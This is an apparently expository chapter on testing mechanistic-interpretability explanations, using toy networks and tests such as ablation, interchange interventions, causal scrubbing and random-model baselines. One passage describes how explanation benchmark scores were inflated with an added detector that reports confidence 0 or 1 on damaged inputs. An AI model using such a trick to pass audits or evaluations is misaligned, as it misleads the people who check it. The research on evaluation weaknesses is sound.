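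Lange's side can reply that people do more with a network than give it inputs. They also remove parts, edit facts, continue its training and monitor its intermediate values. To multiply 12 by 34, the school method adds 48 and 360, while repeated addition goes through 12, 24, 36 and so on. If someone doubles the 48 in a network that uses the school method, the answer changes from 408 to 456. An engineer who believed the network used repeated addition couldn't predict this. Sometimes people also want to know the mechanism itself. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model's written reasoning matches the calculation that produced its answer, and correct answers don't show whether it does.

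If an explanation only has to predict the network's outputs, the lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a network that will only ever receive the 16 inputs it was built for, and researchers should test explanations on increasingly unusual inputs. If an explanation also has to match the network's mechanism, the table is wrong even for those 16 inputs, and researchers also have to intervene inside the network to test explanations.

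For large models, the two positions differ less than they seem to. Real networks have limited size and precision, so two mechanisms that agree on ordinary inputs often fail on different extreme inputs. Repeated addition, for example, would run out of steps on large numbers long before the school method did. As with the eight-digit calculator, someone who knows the mechanism can predict such failures. The disagreement matters most for small, closed tasks and for anyone who plans to change the network rather than just use it.

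## Which tests separate faithful from merely predictive explanations

Researchers who want more from an explanation than correct outputs can choose from several tests, which catch different errors. A tiny network, much like the earlier one with units A and B, makes the differences easy to see. Two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both copy an input $x$ that is either 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 when

$$0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 > 0.25,$$

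and 0 otherwise. If $x = 1$, the sum is 1 and the output is 1. If $x = 0$, both are 0.

Suppose four researchers study this network. The first says $h_1$ decides the output, and the second says $h_2$ does. The third says the network needs both neurons to be active, and the fourth says either one is enough. All four predict the right output for every input, but only the fourth is right about how the network works.

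### Predicting new inputs

The simplest test is to write down what an explanation predicts for inputs that weren't used to find it, then run the network on them. This catches explanations that fit only the examples the researcher studied.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how much data such a test needs when the explanation is a label for a neuron in an image model, such as "cat". A label's accuracy is the share of images on which it agrees with the neuron, because the concept is present and the neuron is active or neither is the case. A researcher measures the accuracy of $|C|$ candidate labels on $n$ images and picks the best. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every measured accuracy is within

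$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the label's true accuracy on images of the same kind. With 1,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, 100 images leave a possible error of 23 percentage points, and 10,000 images reduce it to 2.3.

A bad label can have high accuracy. In one simulation, the neuron is active on 5 per cent of images and the concept appears in 0.1 per cent. The label matches the neuron's activity on 95 per cent of images, almost always because the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive. But the concept appears in fewer than 2 per cent of the images that activate the neuron, so the label explains almost none of its activity.

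More data of the same kind also can't separate two explanations that always agree on such data. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in a model for chest X-rays that seems to detect cloudy lungs but responds to one hospital's markings. If the markings and the cloudy lungs always occur together, the researcher needs X-rays from another hospital. The two-neuron network can't be tested on new kinds of input, because $x$ has no other values.

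### Keeping only the circuit

In a sufficiency test, the researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the circuit can do the task alone. A circuit that lacks an essential part should fail.

*Sparse Transformer* reports such tests on a small language model trained on children's stories. The model almost always completes "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror". When the researchers set all but three MLP neurons to zero, the model kept 96 per cent of the probability of "mirror". Across 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to keep at least 95 per cent.

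A circuit can pass on the inputs that a researcher tries and fail on others that are almost the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits in small image classifiers by checking sample inputs. They then used verification software to test whether each circuit $C$ matched the full network $G$ throughout a small region $\mathcal{Z}$ around those inputs:

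$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } \mathcal{Z}.$$

Only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits passed, depending on the dataset. When Hadad and colleagues ran the verifier at every step of the search, all the resulting circuits passed, and they were only slightly larger. For one set of photographs, they had 19 components on average instead of 16. But finding each circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and the method can't yet handle the largest models.

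This guarantee is much stronger than a good score on a sample, but it covers only outputs, like the proofs of accuracy for the group networks. In the two-neuron network, a verifier would certify $h_1$ alone, because with $h_2$ set to 0, the sum is 0.5 when $x = 1$ and 0 when $x = 0$, so the output is always right. It would certify $h_2$ alone for the same reason.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing neuron. If $x$ is 1 in 60 per cent of the data and the researcher sets $h_2$ to its average, 0.6, the sum is 0.3 when $x = 0$, and the circuit wrongly outputs 1.

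### Removing the circuit

In the opposite test, called necessity or comprehensiveness, the researcher ablates the circuit, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the network can still do the task. If it can, the network doesn't need that circuit.

The three-neuron circuit for "mirror" fails this test badly. When the researchers removed it, the word kept 90 per cent of its probability, so other neurons must also be able to produce it. By contrast, removing an 11-neuron circuit for the word "eat" in another story cut that word's probability to about a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

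A part can be necessary without explaining much. Unplugging a computer stops it from sorting a list, but the plug doesn't explain how it sorts. For a prompt that ends in "cry", removing three neurons cut the word's probability by at least 80 per cent, but the model needed 15 neurons to reproduce the prediction.

Necessity tests can also make an important component look useless, because other components sometimes take over when a researcher removes it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the "hydra effect". In the two-neuron network, removing either $h_1$ or $h_2$ leaves a sum of 0.5 when $x = 1$, so the output doesn't change. Neither neuron is necessary because each is sufficient, so someone who tested only for necessity might conclude that the network uses neither.

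### How to inflate both scores

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how to raise sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without improving an explanation. It studied explanations that highlight the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a model. Scores for circuits work in a similar way. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its answer given the whole text. Sufficiency is its confidence in that answer given only the highlighted words, minus $c$. Comprehensiveness is $c$ minus its confidence in that answer given only the remaining words.

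Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident that a film review is positive. If deleting the highlighted words lowers its confidence to 40 per cent, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

Texts with missing words look different from normal ones, so Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell them apart. When the detector identified a whole review, the original model answered as usual. When it identified a review with the highlighted words removed, the system reported a confidence of 0 in the original answer, which raised comprehensiveness in our example from 0.3 to 0.7. The system reported a confidence of 1 when the detector identified the highlighted words alone.

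This trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one method of highlighting words in film reviews. The system's accuracy on whole reviews didn't change, and the highlights were usually the same. Randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real method had scored without the trick.

An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a detector unless someone adds one, as a company might if it needed a certain score to pass an audit. But the experiment also shows a general weakness of the scores, which is that they depend on how a model responds to damaged inputs, and someone can change that without changing how it handles normal ones. Ablating part of a network likewise creates activations that may never occur in normal use, so a drop in performance can come from the damage itself.

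Others had proposed a remedy called EVAL-X, which trains a separate model on texts with random words missing and then has it predict the answer from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues passed this test as well, by looking up the original model's answer and highlighting words that are common in texts with that answer. With 100 highlighted words, the separate model was right 92.4 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the original model, even though the highlights contained no information about how the original model had reached its answer.

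### Completeness and minimality

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who published the original IOI circuit in 2022, added two tests. A circuit is complete if it keeps behaving like the full network when the researcher removes the same components from both. It is minimal if every component affects the circuit's behavior, at least after the researcher has removed some of the others.

The circuit containing only $h_1$ fails the completeness test. Removing $h_1$ leaves that circuit empty, so its output is always 0, while the full network still produces the right output through $h_2$. The circuit with both neurons is complete. It is also minimal in Wang's sense, because $h_2$ affects the output once $h_1$ is removed.

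Other definitions of minimality would reject that circuit, since it still works after we remove either neuron. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, using a toy network with two binary inputs and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The network combines all six components with exclusive or ($\oplus$), so the equal pairs cancel and the output is $x_2$. A circuit works if its components also combine to give $x_2$.

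- A working circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component that it can't lose. The first five components are an example.
- It is locally minimal if it can't lose any single component. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ meets this condition, although it can lose $v_2$ and $v_3$ together.
- It is subset-minimal if it can't lose any group of components either, like $\{v_2, v_4\}$.
- It is cardinally minimal if no working circuit has fewer components, like $\{v_1\}$.

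A common search algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. Hadad and colleagues prove that this finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. That condition fails here, because $v_1$ works alone but adding $v_2$ changes the output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$.

Even the strictest of these tests can be misleading. The circuits $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$ have no component in common, yet each passes all of them. Each is sufficient, because it works by itself, and necessary, because removing it from the network leaves the output stuck at 0. Each is also subset-minimal and complete. For example, if we remove $v_2$, both the circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and the full network output $x_1 \oplus x_2$.

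None of them is the whole mechanism. If $v_1$ were, removing $v_2$ would not change the output, but it does, from $x_2$ to $x_1 \oplus x_2$. The smallest circuit passed because the components it left out cancelled each other. A researcher has to change those components separately to find the error.

### Changing one step at a time

Interchange interventions test what a step does as well as whether the network needs it. In the two-neuron network, we can copy $h_1$ from a run on one input into a run on the other and leave $h_2$ unchanged. Doing the same swap for $h_2$ and running both inputs normally gives us all four combinations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ values.

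| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Network's output | "$h_1$ decides" | "$h_2$ decides" | "Both are needed" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary inputs produce only the first two rows, and all four explanations get those rows right. The explanations differ on the last two.

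The direction of the swap matters. If we copy $h_1$ from $x = 1$ into a run on $x = 0$, the output changes to 1, as we would expect if $h_1$ decided it. If we copy $h_1$ from $x = 0$ into a run on $x = 1$, the output should then change to 0, but it stays at 1. The explanation "$h_1$ decides" therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 75 per cent over all four pairs of base and source inputs, but it would have 100 per cent if we tested only the first kind of swap.

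Only the explanation "either is enough" matches every row. The first two researchers had each found half of a redundant pair, and their rival circuits are parts of one mechanism. The third researcher had found the right neurons but was wrong about how the network combines them.

In this network we know which activation holds each copy of $x$. In a larger network, a wrong algorithm can reach a high IIA if the alignment map is too flexible, or if the swap works through a route that the network doesn't normally use. For transcoders, a similar test for very small changes is to compare the Jacobians of the layer and its replacement.

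### Resampling what should not matter

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test whether an explanation leaves anything out. The researcher replaces every activation that is irrelevant under the explanation with one from a randomly chosen input. The researcher may also replace relevant activations, but only with ones from inputs that produce the same value at the corresponding step of the explanation. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

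One explanation of the earlier network that adds three numbers is that it first adds the first two. For the input 1, 2, 3, that partial sum is 3. A researcher could replace the activations that hold it with those from a run on 0, 3, 8, where the first two numbers also add up to 3. The output should still be 6. If it changes, the network must be using something else about the first two numbers, such as their individual values.

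Scrubbing rejects the claim that $h_1$ alone decides the output. If the claim were true, $h_2$ would be irrelevant, so we replace $h_2$ with its value on a random input. The output is still right when $x = 1$, but when $x = 0$ it is wrong whenever the new $h_2$ is 1. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the network is right only 75 per cent of the time.

Causal scrubbing doesn't reject the claim that both neurons are needed. Under that explanation both neurons are relevant, so each replacement has the same value as the original activation, and the network never receives a 1 from one neuron and a 0 from the other. Causal scrubbing is therefore good at finding parts that an explanation leaves out, but it can miss a mistake about how the parts work together. An explanation in which every detail of the network is relevant would pass without being tested.

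The result also depends on whether the resampled values come from the same input. Suppose a researcher tests the claim that $v_1$ is the whole mechanism of the exclusive-or network by resampling $v_2$ to $v_5$. If these all come from one other input, they still cancel and the claim passes. If each comes from a different random input, the output is right only half the time.

Hadad and colleagues used a strict variant of this test on their image classifiers. A circuit passed only if its output stayed close to the network's for all the values that the other components could take on inputs from a given region. The usual method finds circuits by setting the other components to zero or to their averages, and between 33 and 63 per cent of those circuits passed, depending on the dataset and the method. They could find circuits of similar size that always passed, but again only for small networks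 and with much more computation.

### Would a random network score as well?

A score means little unless we know what the same analysis produces when there is nothing to find. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Some maps still looked convincing after the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers.

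Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the latent. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models.

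The test could give a low score. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word occurred, the descriptions did little better than chance. A model with random weights still preserves information about the current word, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues did find more complex latents in the trained models, measuring complexity by how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models' later layers, latents responded to a wider range of words, while latents from the random models stayed tied to one word or a few. Their result shows that an easily described latent need not reflect anything the model learned, but it doesn't show that latents from trained models are meaningless.

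*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing a comparison model that suits the claim. A researcher can randomise every weight, randomise one block of layers, or use a copy of the model from early in training. For instance, if a pattern is just as strong when only the word vectors come from the trained model, the later layers can't have learned to compute it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model but made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of using latents to edit particular facts, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

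Training could still make these autoencoders' latents useful, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. But if latents that stay so close to random directions do as well on the standard tests as fully trained ones, those tests can't establish that a fully trained autoencoder has found the model's own features.

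The natural baseline for a circuit is a random circuit of the same size. Mahale found that discovered circuits gave more consistent accounts than random ones, but only for the smaller circuits. Researchers should also vary their own choices, including the metric. In Mahale's analyses, the random seed, which selected the test prompts, explained almost none of the disagreement, while the choice of metric explained much more. Someone who repeated the analysis with five seeds and the same metric could easily mistake a consistent result for a reliable one.

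### Networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can test explanation methods on networks they built to have a known mechanism. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. In its comparison, ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, was much better at finding the true circuits than subnetwork probing. It did about as well as a version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection instead of removing each one to measure it.

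These transformers are very small, and each performs a single task. A method that fails on them probably shouldn't be trusted on a large language model. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on a large model, because a large model uses the same components for many tasks.

The model in *Sparse Transformer* processes ordinary language, though only simple stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, of which exactly eight are active at a time, so the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. On average, these vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the closest vector in a transcoder and 0.465 with the closest vector in a sparse autoencoder.

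For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of a little under 0.25. Both methods found real structure, but even 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The sparse autoencoder had the right number of latents and the right number active, so poor settings don't explain its result. The transcoder's advantage also remained when both methods had the wrong number of active latents.

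Korznikov and colleagues ran an even simpler test on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features that generated them.

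Nobody fully knows how an ordinary language model works, so benchmarks for these models have to test explanations with interventions instead of checking them against a known answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is one such benchmark, with four tasks and five models. Researchers look for circuits in the first part and for the activations that hold a given variable in the second. Distributed alignment search, which trains an alignment map, did best in the second part, where sparse autoencoder latents did no better than plain neurons.

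*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition based on this benchmark. Its score for circuits covers a range of sizes, so a team can't benefit from reporting only the size that suits its method. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well. Methods with nonlinear maps greatly improved the search for variables. Such maps can also find variables in untrained networks, so the winning methods should be required to do much worse on a randomised model.

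### Which tests to run, and in what order

| Test or control | Error it can catch | How a wrong explanation can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new inputs | The explanation fits only the examples used to find it | A different mechanism gives the same outputs |
| Keep only the circuit | The circuit lacks an essential part | The circuit leaves out a redundant copy, or parts that cancel |
| Remove the circuit | The network doesn't need the circuit | The circuit is a small part of the mechanism, or removing it causes unrelated damage |
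| Completeness | The circuit leaves out a backup | The missing parts cancel |
| Interchange interventions | The steps have the wrong roles | The alignment map is too flexible, or the swap uses a dormant route |
| Causal scrubbing | Something the explanation calls irrelevant affects the output | The explanation combines the right parts in the wrong way |
| Randomised network | The method finds the same thing in a network that has learned nothing | The network learned the pattern but doesn't use it |
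| Random circuits of the same size | Any circuit of that size would do as well | Random circuits are an unfairly easy comparison |
| Other seeds and settings | The result depends on the researcher's choices | Every version of the analysis has the same flaw |
| Known mechanism | The method gives wrong answers | The method works only on simple networks |

It makes sense to begin with tests that are cheap and can rule out a whole method, and to leave the most demanding interventions for explanations that survive:

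1. State the claim exactly, including the inputs it covers and whether it describes the whole mechanism or a part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against measuring one thing and claiming another. If a simple classifier can read a property off the activations, for example, that doesn't show that the network computes or uses it.
2. Try the method on a network with a known mechanism and on a randomised copy of the network under study. If it fails on the first or does equally well on the second, the explanation needs other evidence.
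3. Predict the outputs for new inputs, including some of an unfamiliar kind.
4. Keep only the circuit, then remove it, using more than one kind of replacement activation. Compare the results with those for random circuits of the same size.
5. List the interventions for which rival explanations predict different outputs, and carry those out first. Agree on the permitted alignment maps beforehand.
6. Resample everything that the surviving explanation calls irrelevant, with each component drawn from a different input.
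7. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings, and keep only the conclusions that don't depend on them.

Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs can reasonably stop after the third step, but editing the network also requires the fifth and sixth. In the two-neuron network, an engineer who believed that $h_1$ decided the output might disable it to stop the network from outputting 1, but $h_2$ could still produce that output.
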